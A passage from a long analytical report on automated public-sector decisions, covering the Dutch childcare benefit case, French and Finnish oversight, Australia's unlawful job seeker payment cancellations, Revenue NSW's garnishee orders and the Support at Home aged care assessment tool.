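The Dutch Nationale ombudsman's *Een burger is geen dataset* ("A citizen is not a dataset", 2021) later set out general standards under which government bodies that use data and algorithms should be clear, accessible and focused on solutions. Ombudsman Van Zutphen wanted to avoid a "black box" in which people no longer know whom they are dealing with, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. In its May 2021 reply, the Ministerie van BZK's *Rapport De burger is geen dataset*, the government agreed with him that trust is a foundation of the rule of law.

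These standards fit the 232 families well. Clear letters, an official who could answer questions and a telephone call about the missing receipt might have spared many of them years of trouble. The standards are less help to someone who suspects that a model treats people like them unfairly, because even a courteous and well-informed official sees only one file at a time.

France's national ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, also handles discrimination complaints. Its main report on algorithms in public services, *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), focuses on how much humans are really involved in partly automated decisions and what agencies tell the people affected. It leaves discrimination largely to later work. The office receives few complaints about algorithms because people contest the result of a decision more than the process, which they usually cannot see.

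Since 2016, French law has set transparency rules for algorithms that public bodies use to make, or help make, decisions about individuals. A witness from Odap, a group that compiles an inventory of public algorithms, told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in the 2025–26 session that these rules have not been enough. The witness said agencies still often fail to disclose that a system exists, what it costs or what effects it has.

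The main French court case on risk scoring began in October 2024, when fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the family benefits agency from using a score to choose which recipients to check. An association can challenge the scoring of all recipients at once, whereas a recipient who objects to a single check will usually end up arguing about their own rent or income.

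### Would publishing the model have helped?

The 232 families needed to know which payment they had failed to prove, how to apply again, and that they could object. Publishing the model would not have helped them, because the model had not selected them.

An explanation of the risk score would have been a little more useful to the parents whom the model did select. A mother who learned that the distance to her childminder had raised her score could have explained that the childminder was her sister. But the official still had to decide whether she met the legal conditions, and she needed the right receipts to show that she did.

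Publishing the list of indicators would have mattered most for detecting discrimination. Anyone who saw nationality on the list could have asked in 2013 the questions that the data protection authority asked years later. The authority could see from the scorecards that the model used nationality directly, so it did not need statistics on all applicants.

Statistics are necessary when the unfairness is indirect. The ministry reported that the 1,000 highest risk scores for childcare benefit over-represented certain groups, including people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000. It thought this was partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

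Suppose 10,000 families apply, 1,000 of them without Dutch nationality, and officials check the 100 families with the highest risk scores. If 30 of those are non-Dutch, the model has selected 3% of the non-Dutch families and about 0.8% of the Dutch ones (70 out of 9,000), so a non-Dutch family is almost four times as likely to be checked. No parent could work this out from their own file, even with their score and every weight in the model. The agency might also reply that the non-Dutch families had made more mistakes, and testing that would require comparing error rates in a random sample of both groups. An ombudsman or data protection authority can demand such data, but a parent would find it very hard to obtain, even with a lawyer.

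The ministry also told parliament that it could not hand over the model itself, because it was a software application that could not easily be turned into readable documents. It sent more than seventy documents about the model instead. Yet the data protection authority had already obtained eight scorecards covering March 2016 to April 2019. An expert working for parents could have used these scorecards, though they are hard to read. The one from May 2018, for example, gives 8 points for one answer on nationality and −1 for the other, which means little without the rest of the card.

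### Does openness help fraudsters?

Agencies have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. If applicants know that a small personal contribution or a distance of 10 kilometres raises their score, dishonest ones can enter different figures. Publishing the exact cut-off would make this even easier. Investigators may also have to withhold details from a suspect until they have secured the evidence, and in 2017 the tax administration reserved the right to do so.

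The argument is weaker once an official has opened a check. Toeslagen told the ombudsman that it ended the 232 families' benefit without first asking them for documents because it wanted to prevent them from creating evidence. Van Zutphen replied that people could forge evidence at any stage, so this did not justify skipping the reminder and the suspension. Naming a missing receipt would also have revealed little, because Toeslagen had already told parents that it wanted proof of every payment, and a forger could have worked from that general list.

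Agencies can also tell people why they were selected without publishing the whole model. Toeslagen tried this in 2021, in a pilot with 500 housing benefit applications. It replaced the weighted score with simple signals, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which might mean that the applicant was unsure which figure to enter. The official knew why the application was selected and told the applicant. This explanation could teach someone planning fraud not to change the rent too often, but it also meant that an honest tenant could correct the figure straight away. The ministry was still evaluating the pilot when it wrote to parliament.

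The best compromise is probably for the agency to give the full list of weights to a regulator in confidence and publish older versions once they are out of use. Staff regularly retrained the childcare model, so an old scorecard would have been of limited use to someone trying to cheat. This only works if the agency keeps its records and answers truthfully, and the Dutch agency did neither consistently.

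The United Kingdom now faces the same choices with its November 2026 live test of a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Claimants will need to know what the reviewer doubts and which documents would resolve those doubts. A test is also the easiest time to collect the data that was hard to reconstruct in the Netherlands: the scores of everyone in the test, the groups they belong to, and the results of checks on a random sample.

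## What happens when the software does not follow the law?

Toeslagen's officials broke Dutch law by skipping steps the statute required. In Australia's scheme for penalising job seekers, hundreds of payment cancellations were unlawful even though officials and software followed their instructions exactly, because nobody had updated the instructions after Parliament changed the law.

### How the Targeted Compliance Framework works

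Many Australians on unemployment benefit must complete tasks in return, such as applying for a minimum number of jobs and going to appointments. Private companies under government contract, called employment services providers, set these tasks for most people. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has governed what happens when people do not complete them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, Services Australia pays and stops the benefit, and a largely automated system supports both.

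The Commonwealth Ombudsman's August 2025 report sets out the stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Green Zone | A first failure without a valid reason brings a demerit and a move to the Warning Zone | Usually the provider |
| Warning Zone, third demerit | Interview about whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements | Provider |
| Warning Zone, fifth demerit | Second check of capability; a person found capable enters the Penalty Zone | Services Australia |
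| Penalty Zone, first failure | Loss of one week's payment | Services Australia decides whether there was a reasonable excuse |
| Penalty Zone, second failure | Loss of two weeks' payment | Same |
| Penalty Zone, third failure | Cancellation; the person goes four weeks without payment and must reapply | Same |

A person returns to the Green Zone if either check finds them incapable of meeting the requirements, or if they meet every requirement for six months in the Warning Zone or three months in the Penalty Zone. Someone who reapplies after a cancellation goes back to the start of the Penalty Zone.

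The third penalty is severe. In 2025 the JobSeeker Payment was usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, already below the A$978 that researchers estimated as the poverty line for a single adult.

### A change from "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 required officials to cancel a person's payment at the third penalty if the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. The section then changed from "must" to "may", so an official who had rejected the person's excuse also had to consider whether cancelling was the right response for that person.

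Suppose someone with two penalties oversleeps, misses a 9 am appointment and turns up at 2 pm. Oversleeping is probably not a reasonable excuse, so under the old wording the official had to cancel. Under the new wording the official could decide that four weeks without income was too harsh for being five hours late, especially if the person might lose their home. The government's explanatory memorandum gave a similar example of someone who attends later the same day.

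The software did not allow for the second question, and officials did not consider it on their own initiative. As soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment, as it had since 2018. The Act required that result on 7 April 2022, but an identical cancellation the next day was unlawful.

These cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Some might have lost their payment anyway if an official had weighed their circumstances, and DEWR has had to review each decision. The system wrongly cancelled the payments of another 45 people after the pause in July 2024. Those cancellations came under a different section, for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks, and DEWR did not pause them until 24 September.

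The Act allows the Secretary, who heads DEWR, to arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own, so using a computer was not unlawful in itself. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretionary decision. The job seeker case did not depend on that question, because neither a person nor a program had exercised the discretion.

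### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR's officials had asked for the amendment, thinking it would only bring the Act into line with existing practice. The policy team knew the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

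Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake. In April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia's work. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman how it had reached that view.

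The Ombudsman accepted that the amendment was a small part of a large bill that officials had to prepare quickly. That is a fair excuse for missing the problem in April 2021, but the amendment took effect almost a year later, so officials had enough time to look again.

### Why the checks found nothing

DEWR tests its software before each release to see whether the code matches the business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. In a test of the third penalty, a tester would enter "no reasonable excuse" and expect the system to cancel the payment. The software would pass every time, because the mistake was in the business rule. The Ombudsman advises agencies to start testing from the legislation, but could not establish that DEWR's tests did so.

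Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that lacked support in legislation. It was unlikely to find these decisions because the agency believed the legislation supported them.

Tests against business rules are better at finding ordinary programming errors, but DEWR was slow to fix those too. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that had been keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long since 2018, and in June 2021 they found a similar one. The two errors affected 1,165 people, and DEWR did not fix them until August and September 2023. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that DEWR has repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such faults. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte, which DEWR had hired to examine the system, concluded that it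 could not vouch for the system's decisions.

Parliament had tried to prevent such problems. The 2022 Act required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules for digital employment services covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted the framework but postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would fit a planned government-wide policy on automation. By August 2025 it was still not in place. The Ombudsman said that DEWR could have made a framework and revised it later, which is hard to dispute.

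It is less certain that the framework would have prevented the cancellations, because the draft called for quality assurance of automated processes and DEWR thought its existing checks already provided that. Unless the framework had specifically required testing against the statute, DEWR might have kept running the same tests.

### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice about this. It received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. It did not brief the Ombudsman's office until 27 November.

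The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But by March 2024, the draft advice indicated that the risk was close to a certainty, and the Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had chosen to let job seekers bear it.

A rough calculation supports this criticism. If the 964 cases were spread evenly over 27 months, there were about 36 a month, so 100 to 150 people lost their payments after the draft advice arrived. Four weeks' benefit at 2025 rates was A$1,400 to A$1,700 a person, so pausing in March would have cost the government perhaps A$250,000 at most.

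A temporary pause would hardly have breached the Act, which now said DEWR "may" cancel. The legal doubt was about whether DEWR had to consider not cancelling. This does not mean a department can drop a statutory penalty every time a lawyer has doubts about it.

### What a letter could not show

Even a detailed, accurate letter would not have revealed the fault to the person who overslept. It could have given the date of the appointment, the excuse, the official's reason for rejecting it, the two earlier penalties and the section of the Act. But the person would also have needed to know that the section had changed and that the official had never considered whether to cancel. A lawyer who looked up the section would have seen "may" and probably assumed that somebody had made a choice.

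In a Robodebt case, a person could at least compare the software's figures with their own payslips. Here, the agencies held the evidence. An appeal might not have revealed it, because a tribunal makes a fresh decision and could have restored the payment based on the person's circumstances without asking how the software worked.

The fault was easier to see across many cases. Officials with a real choice will sometimes decide not to cancel, but this system cancelled every time an excuse was rejected at the third penalty. Anyone who knew that the law had changed and saw this pattern in the figures would have had good reason to ask questions. DEWR and Services Australia had the figures. The Ombudsman could have demanded them but had no particular reason to do so until DEWR came forward.

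### Repairs and the return of penalties

DEWR accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. By then the Secretary had also paused the one- and two-week reductions and the cancellations for people who refused or lost a job. In August 2025 she promised not to resume any of them until DEWR could clearly show that the process complied with the law, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

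The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, included coverage of the letters people had received and the plans for compensation. That month the government funded compensation and a programme of repairs. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that human decision-makers would consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any family violence, before reducing or cancelling payments to people who had not met their obligations. It also promised that during 2026 it would fix known system faults, rewrite its guidelines and remove automated decisions "where required by law".

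The Secretary announced on 19 October 2026 that cancellations would return a week later. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group for people on welfare, sits on DEWR's reference group for the scheme. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), it objected that DEWR had left important questions unanswered. *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026) reported that the penalties resumed anyway.

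DEWR and the campaigners describe the restored system differently. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the resumed rules allow cancellation without human oversight, which seems to contradict the December promise. Both accounts could be partly true, since DEWR undertook to remove automation only where the law required it, and it might keep automatic cancellation under sections that it believes leave no discretion. Those sections matter because the centre says the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause, and the rule that affected 964 people can account for only a small fraction of them.

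### Finland's automated tax decisions

In Finland, the question was whether the law allowed software to make the decisions at all. The Parliamentary Ombudsman and deputies check whether public authorities obey the law. One deputy, Maija Sakslin, looked into the Tax Administration in 2018 after taxpayers complained of incorrect decisions (Hirvonen, 2022).

Suksi describes two incidents in *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*. In the first, the Tax Administration had contradictory information about which type of tax a return concerned, and a series of automatic letters failed to clear this up. The software then charged the taxpayer for tax they had already paid, plus a 20% increase and a late penalty. The Tax Administration removed the charge after the taxpayer asked for a correction. In the second, the software sent 11,000 farmers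 and other primary producers groundless letters threatening them with estimated tax bills and increases. The Tax Administration said none of them had to pay anything as a result.

In the operation behind these incidents, the Tax Administration sent about 300,000 reminders about missing returns and made more than 112,000 estimated assessments, with a 25% increase, each year without any person taking part. The letters gave a general telephone number, answered by staff who had not worked on the decisions. Sakslin thought this made it unclear how a taxpayer could get expert help or find out the reasons for a decision.

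Sakslin's decision of 20 November 2019, case EOAK/3379/2018, went further than the complaints. Finland's constitution requires public authorities to base their use of power on an Act of Parliament, but the tax statutes covered automation only as a way of investigating a case, not of deciding it. The constitution also makes officials answerable for their conduct in office, through criminal law and claims for damages. If no official took part in an assessment, it was unclear who would answer for it. She concluded that the procedure was unlawful because it was not based on precise legislation that protected good administration, taxpayers' legal rights and official responsibility.

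The finding covered correct assessments as well as wrong ones. Two years later the Chancellor of Justice, another Finnish overseer of legality, examined automated decisions at the national social insurance agency. He also found that they lacked an adequate legal basis, although he did not suspect the agency of failing to protect its customers' rights.

Sakslin's decision did not stop the automated assessments. Australia could pause its cancellations cheaply, but the Finnish government later estimated that the Tax Administration would need 872 more full-time staff if it could not automate the types of decision covered by the proposed tax law. Sakslin cited this estimate in a statement published by the Ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022), and noted that work on legislation had begun promptly after her decision. The legislation took years to finish. General rules for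 automated decisions in public administration came into force on 1 May 2023, according to a master's thesis by Siivonen. Rules on automated tax decisions followed in 2024, according to Lahtinen's *Verovelvollisen oikeusturva automaattisessa päätöksentekoprosessissa* (2024).

A Ministry of Justice working group had prepared the general reform. Vainio, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring agencies to describe their automated processes, tell people when software had decided their case, and normally automate only decisions that people could ask the agency to correct. The Korkein hallinto-oikeus (2022), Finland's supreme administrative court, noted that the draft would not let software decide those requests or impose punitive penalties.

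The draft tax law made exceptions to both limits. The Tax Administration could automate late fees and tax increases, and its software could accept a taxpayer's request for correction without involving an official. Sakslin thought that accepting a request did not in itself endanger a taxpayer's legal protection. But she warned that if software had also made the original decision, the taxpayer might have no right at all to demand that a person take part, and she opposed a national law that bypassed the European Union's data protection rules in this way. She also objected that the wording on penalties was so open that software could impose them even where the law called for judgement. The government expected agencies to set narrower limits in their own instructions, but Sakslin wanted the limits in the Act. The Australian case supports her, because DEWR's instructions had come to differ from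 the statute.

### Explaining a decision and showing the authority for it

An agency can clearly explain to a person how it reached a decision and still lack legal authority for it. The agency must be able to point to a law that allows both the decision and the way it was made, and it must have followed that law at every step.

| System | An adequate explanation | The authority that was missing |
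|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The software spread a year's pay evenly over the fortnights | A law allowing a debt to rest on that average alone |
| Job seeker cancellations | The person missed an appointment and an official rejected the excuse | An official's decision that cancelling was the right response |
| Finnish tax assessments | No return arrived, so the software estimated the tax and added 25% | An Act allowing software to decide without an official |

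A better explanation would have helped many people challenge their Robodebt debts, because the averages were often wrong and they could show it. It would have done little for the job seekers, and a Finnish taxpayer whose estimate was accurate would have had nothing to dispute except the procedure. It is unreasonable to expect people who have just lost their income to investigate whether the software behind the decision had legal authority. The agency should have to show that authority in advance, in a form an ombudsman can check.

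The Finnish reform provides for something close to this. The government's bill, published by the Finnish parliament, requires quality control and a formal decision to put an automated process into use. According to Sakslin's 2022 statement, that decision must record, among other things, the legal provisions that the process applies. In Australia, such a record would have listed section 42AF(2), and anyone amending the section could have looked up which software depended on it.

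But a record made in 2018 would have helped only if someone had looked at it again in 2022, and DEWR's officials were convinced that nothing had changed. A stronger rule would suspend an automated step whenever Parliament amends the provision it applies, until a lawyer who has watched the software run confirms in writing that the software still matches the amended provision.

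## Does approval by an official make an automated decision safe?

In the job seeker case, nobody considered whether cancelling a payment was the right response. An obvious remedy is to have an official approve what the software proposes. Revenue NSW, which collects fines and state taxes in New South Wales, added this step in March 2019, after the state's Ombudsman questioned whether its software could lawfully take money from people's bank accounts. In *Revenue NSW* (2024), a special report to the state parliament, the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, found that the step had been defective for three years.

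### How the software reached a bank account

A garnishee order makes someone who owes money to a debtor pay the creditor instead. It might go to an employer, who hands over part of the debtor's wages, or to a bank, which legally owes its customers the money in their accounts. Once, only courts could make these orders, after considering the debt and the debtor's circumstances. Since 1998 the Fines Act has allowed the agency that is now Revenue NSW to make them itself, without telling the debtor beforehand.

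By the time of the order, Revenue NSW has normally sent three notices, and the state transport authority has suspended the person's licence or vehicle registration where possible. The notices warn of further enforcement, but people usually discover the order itself when money is missing from their account.

The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes how the software chose debtors for garnishee orders. Each day a program called the Debt Profile Report picked the next step for every debtor, using more than 120 pieces of information about each person and more than 130 rules. To qualify for a garnishee order, a person had to be between 18 and 70, owe at least A$20, and not have contacted or paid Revenue NSW in the past 14 days. The program also estimated how likely each kind of enforcement was to succeed, based on results for similar debtors.

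People came first in the queue if their bank had responded to an earlier order by reporting too little money to cover the debt. Next came people who had recently defaulted on a payment plan, and then people whose bank Revenue NSW already knew. This ranking made sense for a debt collector, because an earlier partial payment proves that an account exists, but it gave priority to people who had recently been short of money.

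Every night the software sent a file of names, dates of birth, addresses and amounts to Australia's four largest banks. Revenue NSW often did not know where a person banked, so it tried one bank after another. If a bank found an account with too little money, the software could try again after 14 days, up to three times.

Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The 2018–19 orders concerned about 237,500 people, an average of nearly seven each. Revenue from garnishee orders grew much less, from A$10.1 million in 2012–13 to A$11.5 million in 2019–20, although Revenue NSW suspended the system for the last three months of that year because of the pandemic. From January 2016 the software issued orders to the four banks without any official approving them.

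### Complaints and the first repairs

Complaints to the Ombudsman about garnishee orders rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. Many complainants accepted that they owed the fine but objected that the order had emptied their account without warning. Some found out at a supermarket checkout or when they could not buy a ticket home. Some lived on benefits and had lost their only income. Revenue NSW gave an initial refund of A$100 to people who claimed hardship, but its policy at the time did not recognise hardship as a reason to refund more. Some complainants said that staff had told them to borrow from their families.

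The Ombudsman's office suggested a minimum balance by mid-2014. Revenue NSW introduced one in August 2016, five months after the office opened a formal investigation, though it says that other bodies had also asked for it. Banks had to leave at least A$447.70 in the account. If a person had A$700 and owed A$500, the bank could take A$252.30 and the person still owed the rest. Parliament later put the minimum into law, and by April 2024 it was A$587.50.

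Federal law separately protects the benefit payments a person received in the past four weeks, minus what they withdrew in that time. Someone who received A$1,600 and withdrew A$700 should keep A$900, which is more than the state minimum. Revenue NSW left this calculation to the banks and did not check it.

In September 2018 Revenue NSW added a machine learning model to keep vulnerable people out of the process. It trained the model on the records of about 60,000 people its staff had already found eligible for a refund, and excluded anyone whose probability of vulnerability the model put above 35%. In November 2018 this excluded about 2,800 people, with debts of up to A$27 million. Revenue NSW also had a financial reason to exclude vulnerable people, since it collected less from them and had to process more of their refund requests.

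Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate, which is hard to interpret. The model classed fewer than 5% of customers as vulnerable. If "accurate" means the share of all customers classified correctly, a model that classed nobody as vulnerable might have scored almost as well. The model may also be worse at recognising people in hardship who have never asked for help, because it learned from data about people who had dealt with Revenue NSW's staff. Miller's investigation did not cover the model's design.

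Complaints fell to 118 in 2016–17, then to 96 in 2017–18 and 40 in 2018–19, while the number of orders kept growing. Officials began approving orders only in March 2019, so approval cannot explain most of this fall. Miller thought the minimum balance and the vulnerability model were likely causes.

### What the official saw

In March 2019 Revenue NSW added the approval step instead of seeking legal advice, which the Ombudsman's office had suggested three months earlier. It believed that the new step removed any doubt and made the advice unnecessary.

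From then on, an official received a Check Summary Report each day before the file went to the banks. This one report covered everyone on the day's list, with a red or green light beside each of 27 criteria. For example, a green light might mean that everyone on the list was over 18, or that nobody on it was known to be dead. The official also received a spreadsheet of raw data. If every light was green, the official approved the whole list.

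The lights were almost always green, because the Debt Profile Report had already applied the same criteria when it chose the names. A red light appeared only if there was a mistake in the program's code or a mismatch between its rules and those of the Check Summary Report. One appeared on 23 March 2020 for a company on a list of 7,386 names, and staff removed the company so that a specialist team could consider it.

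An official who spent ten seconds on each of those 7,386 names would have needed more than 20 hours. The procedure did not require this, and nobody had to open an individual file as long as the lights stayed green.

### Who has to be satisfied?

Under the Fines Act, the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who heads Revenue NSW, may make a garnishee order against a person "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against them. The Commissioner can delegate this power to a public servant but not to a program. The Ombudsman's office eventually commissioned legal advice from two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford.

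They advised in October 2020 that the orders issued without an official between 2016 and March 2019 were unlawful. No authorised person had been satisfied of anything, and they could not identify anyone who had made the decisions.

The position after March 2019 was less clear. An authorised official issued the orders, but Emmett and Pulsford considered that the official also had to reason their way to the decision. If officials approved a list merely because the lights were green, the software was still in effect making the decision. The barristers accepted that an official could deal with many debtors at once without reading every file, provided the official had thought about what information they were leaving out and had good grounds to believe it would not change the result.

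It was doubtful whether the Check Summary Report gave officials enough information for that. Before Revenue NSW can make an order of this kind, the fine must remain unpaid for 21 days after Revenue NSW has asked the transport authority to act. One light on the report was labelled "Period for Issue after EN" and showed 21 days. Emmett and Pulsford could not tell whether this was the period required by the Act, or whether the officials knew. The explanations that Revenue NSW added in 2022, reproduced in the NSW Ombudsman's *Appendices, Revenue NSW*, show that it was a different period, because "EN" stood for "examination notice", a demand for information from the debtor. Another light covers the period in the Act.

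### Wrong, but perhaps lawful

Miller opened a new investigation in June 2023 and reported in April 2024. The table gives his findings on fines.

| Period | Official's part | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | None at the point of decision | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved a list on the basis of unexplained lights | Wrong |
| Since March 2022 | Approves a list after a written declaration, with each light explained | No adverse finding |

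Miller also found that Revenue NSW had acted contrary to law from March 2018 to March 2019 by using the automated system for other state debts, such as ambulance bills.

Revenue NSW argued that its decisions after March 2019 were lawful even though the system was "imperfect". It said the decision was simple, and the officials had the right rank and training and understood both the Act and the lights. It also argued that a poor form does not make a decision unlawful if the person filling it in has properly considered the decision.

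Miller accepted this last point. Lawful decisions were possible under the system, and he had no direct evidence against Revenue NSW's account, such as testimony from officials that they had approved lists without thinking. He therefore made no finding on whether the decisions were contrary to law. He still called the conduct wrong, because the system did not give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly record how they made them.

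This finding was cautious and probably right on that evidence. Interviews with the officials might have revealed more, including how long they spent on a list, what they thought each light meant, and whether they had ever held back a name when every light was green. Revenue NSW had kept such thin records that little else could show whether its officials had made real decisions. The finding also affected fewer orders than the dates suggest, because Revenue NSW suspended all or most of the system during the pandemic for much of the period after March 2020.

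### A better form

Revenue NSW first changed the Check Summary Report in May 2021, after seeing the barristers' opinion. It added five lights, one of which showed whether anyone had a pending application for a payment plan. It also added a statement that the legal conditions were met, but the statement cited sections of the Act without explaining them.

More substantial changes in March 2022 added a plain explanation of each light and required the official to tick a box. By ticking it, the official declared that they had read and understood the document, were satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement, and knew that they were "not bound to follow" the green lights and could consider seizing property or placing a charge on land instead. On 12 December 2022, one such document covered 2,134 people.

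Lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough. Emmett and another barrister advised in May 2023 that the process still did not comply with the Act, because a ticked box did not show that an official had weighed a garnishee order against the other kinds of enforcement. The state's Solicitor General, its senior legal adviser, concluded in August 2023 that the process was lawful. In his view, officials only had to be satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement, and did not have to compare the options in every case.

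Miller adopted the Solicitor General's view. Both sides had reasonable arguments, no court had ruled on the question, and an agency can reasonably rely on such advice. But the Solicitor General had thought it unlikely that Parliament wanted officials to consider alternatives for every debtor, partly because there would be so many decisions, and Miller warned that this reasoning would be circular if the number was high only because of the software. When Parliament passed the Act in 1996, the debate focused on licence suspensions and property seizures, and the minister's speech introducing the bill did not mention garnishee orders.

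The declaration also makes an order harder to challenge. According to the Solicitor General, a debtor would have to prove that the official had not read or understood the document, and a court would probably infer from the ticked box that the official had. A debtor has almost no way to disprove this. Even a successful challenge would leave the fine in place, so Miller thought a court case unlikely. The box is useful evidence that somebody took responsibility, but it protects Revenue NSW more than the debtor.

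### Would an official notice a mistake?

The Check Summary Report is good at catching programming mistakes. For example, if a programmer accidentally deletes the rule that excludes bankrupt people, a red light should appear the next morning. But the lights use the same records as the Debt Profile Report, so if those records give the wrong date of birth, or do not show that a person has died, both reports will be wrong and the light will be green.

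The lights also do not cover everything that matters. One woman complained that an order had taken money her pension fund had released to her because of hardship. A letter from her explaining this would not have changed any of the lights. The Solicitor General thought there was a low risk that Revenue NSW would act unlawfully by ignoring this kind of information on a debtor's file.

Officials may also become less careful over time, for several reasons listed in the NSW Ombudsman's 2021 report on automation. People tend to trust figures that look objective. Officials are unlikely to be blamed for accepting a wrong result from the software, but they take a personal risk if they overrule it. Officials with doubts may not know whom to ask, because the technical staff work elsewhere. The report cites a Commonwealth Ombudsman review of immigration detention, in which staff tended to trust information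 from their computer systems even when other sources contradicted it.

None of this proves that officials at Revenue NSW missed errors. Both careful officials with accurate lists and careless officials who never looked would produce a long run of approvals. Revenue NSW could check whether its officials miss errors by adding 100 fictitious debtors to its lists over several months, 50 recorded as dead and 50 with a letter on file describing serious hardship. If the lights worked, officials would probably remove the 50 dead debtors but leave all 50 letter writers on the lists, since the Check Summary Report does not show letters. Repeating the test each year would show whether officials were becoming less attentive.

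### The government's response

In 2021 the Labor opposition called the system "Robodebt 2.0", according to The New Daily's *Revenue NSW used Robodebt-like technology*. Labor was in government by the time Miller reported, and the NSW Government announced the same day that Revenue NSW would carry out all his recommendations. These were to:

- exclude anyone with a pending request to have the fine written off, and show this clearly on the Check Summary Report;
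- find any relevant submissions from debtors, and either deal with those cases by hand or point them out to the official;
- remind banks not to take protected benefit payments, refer suspected breaches to the financial complaints body, and help people to complain;
- explain on its website what garnishee orders are and how to challenge them.

The recommendation on debtors' submissions is the most relevant to approval, because it gives the official a decision to make that the software has not already made. Miller made no formal finding about Revenue NSW's failure to take legal advice before automating the orders, because agencies had little guidance in 2016. He warned that the same failure today could itself be maladministration.

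### What approval needs

Officials need information that the software has not already used, such as a letter, a note of a telephone call or the original record behind a doubtful entry. Seeing the same data again can help them find a programming error, but they learn nothing new about the person. They also need to know what each light means and what it leaves out.

Officials need enough time to use the information they have, and they won't have that time if they must examine every name. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,134 people listed on 12 December 2022 would take about 178 hours. If 3% of them, or 64 people, had sent in something the software could not classify, an official could read those files in a little over five hours at the same pace and approve the rest as a group.

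Officials also need the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. An official who holds back a name should not have to justify the delay to a manager who is tracking the number of orders. Australian aged care assessors had the opposite problem. They had met the person but could not change the software's result.

Finally, there should be a record of what the official looked at, which names they removed and why. Such a record would have let Miller judge the decisions of 2019 to 2022 from the files. If it showed no removals in a year, that would also be a reason to test whether the approval was doing any good.

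Agencies should not treat an official's approval as a substitute for checking the system itself. Revenue NSW made this mistake in 2019. In a later survey, reported in iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*, the Ombudsman found that agencies sometimes assume a process is not automated if a person is involved.

Even a conscientious official with all of this can do little for a debtor who has never replied to a letter, because the file may contain nothing to alert the official. Such debtors depend on rules that apply to everyone, like the minimum balance, which protects them even if no one recognises that they need it.

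## Who can change a result that follows the rules but does not fit the person?

Revenue NSW's officials could hold back an order but knew little about the debtor. Australian aged care assessors know much more about the older people they assess, because they meet them and ask about their health and daily life. But software turns the answers into a level of funding, which the assessors cannot change.

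### From an interview to a yearly budget

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, personal care and housework so that older people can stay in their own homes. Anyone who wants to join goes through the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire with scoring rules behind it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released internal papers under freedom of information law that explain most of the process:

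1. An assessor, who works for an organisation under government contract, interviews the person and records the answers. The assessor can add up to 11 clinically validated tests where they are relevant.
2. The classification algorithm uses the answers to work out what the person can do, how much of the help they need they already have, and whether "compounding factors" make their situation more complex than that of similar people.
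3. The result is one of eight Support at Home classes, a place in a separate home support programme, or no ongoing help at home.
4. For Support at Home, a separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for funding.
5. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the services and the class.

Each class comes with a yearly budget. These are the amounts from November 2025, as listed in Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*

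| Class | Yearly budget | Increase over the class below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$10,731 | – |
| 2 | A$16,034 | A$5,303 |
| 3 | A$21,966 | A$5,931 |
| 4 | A$29,696 | A$7,731 |
| 5 | A$39,697 | A$10,001 |
| 6 | A$48,114 | A$8,417 |
| 7 | A$58,148 | A$10,034 |
| 8 | A$78,106 | A$19,958 |

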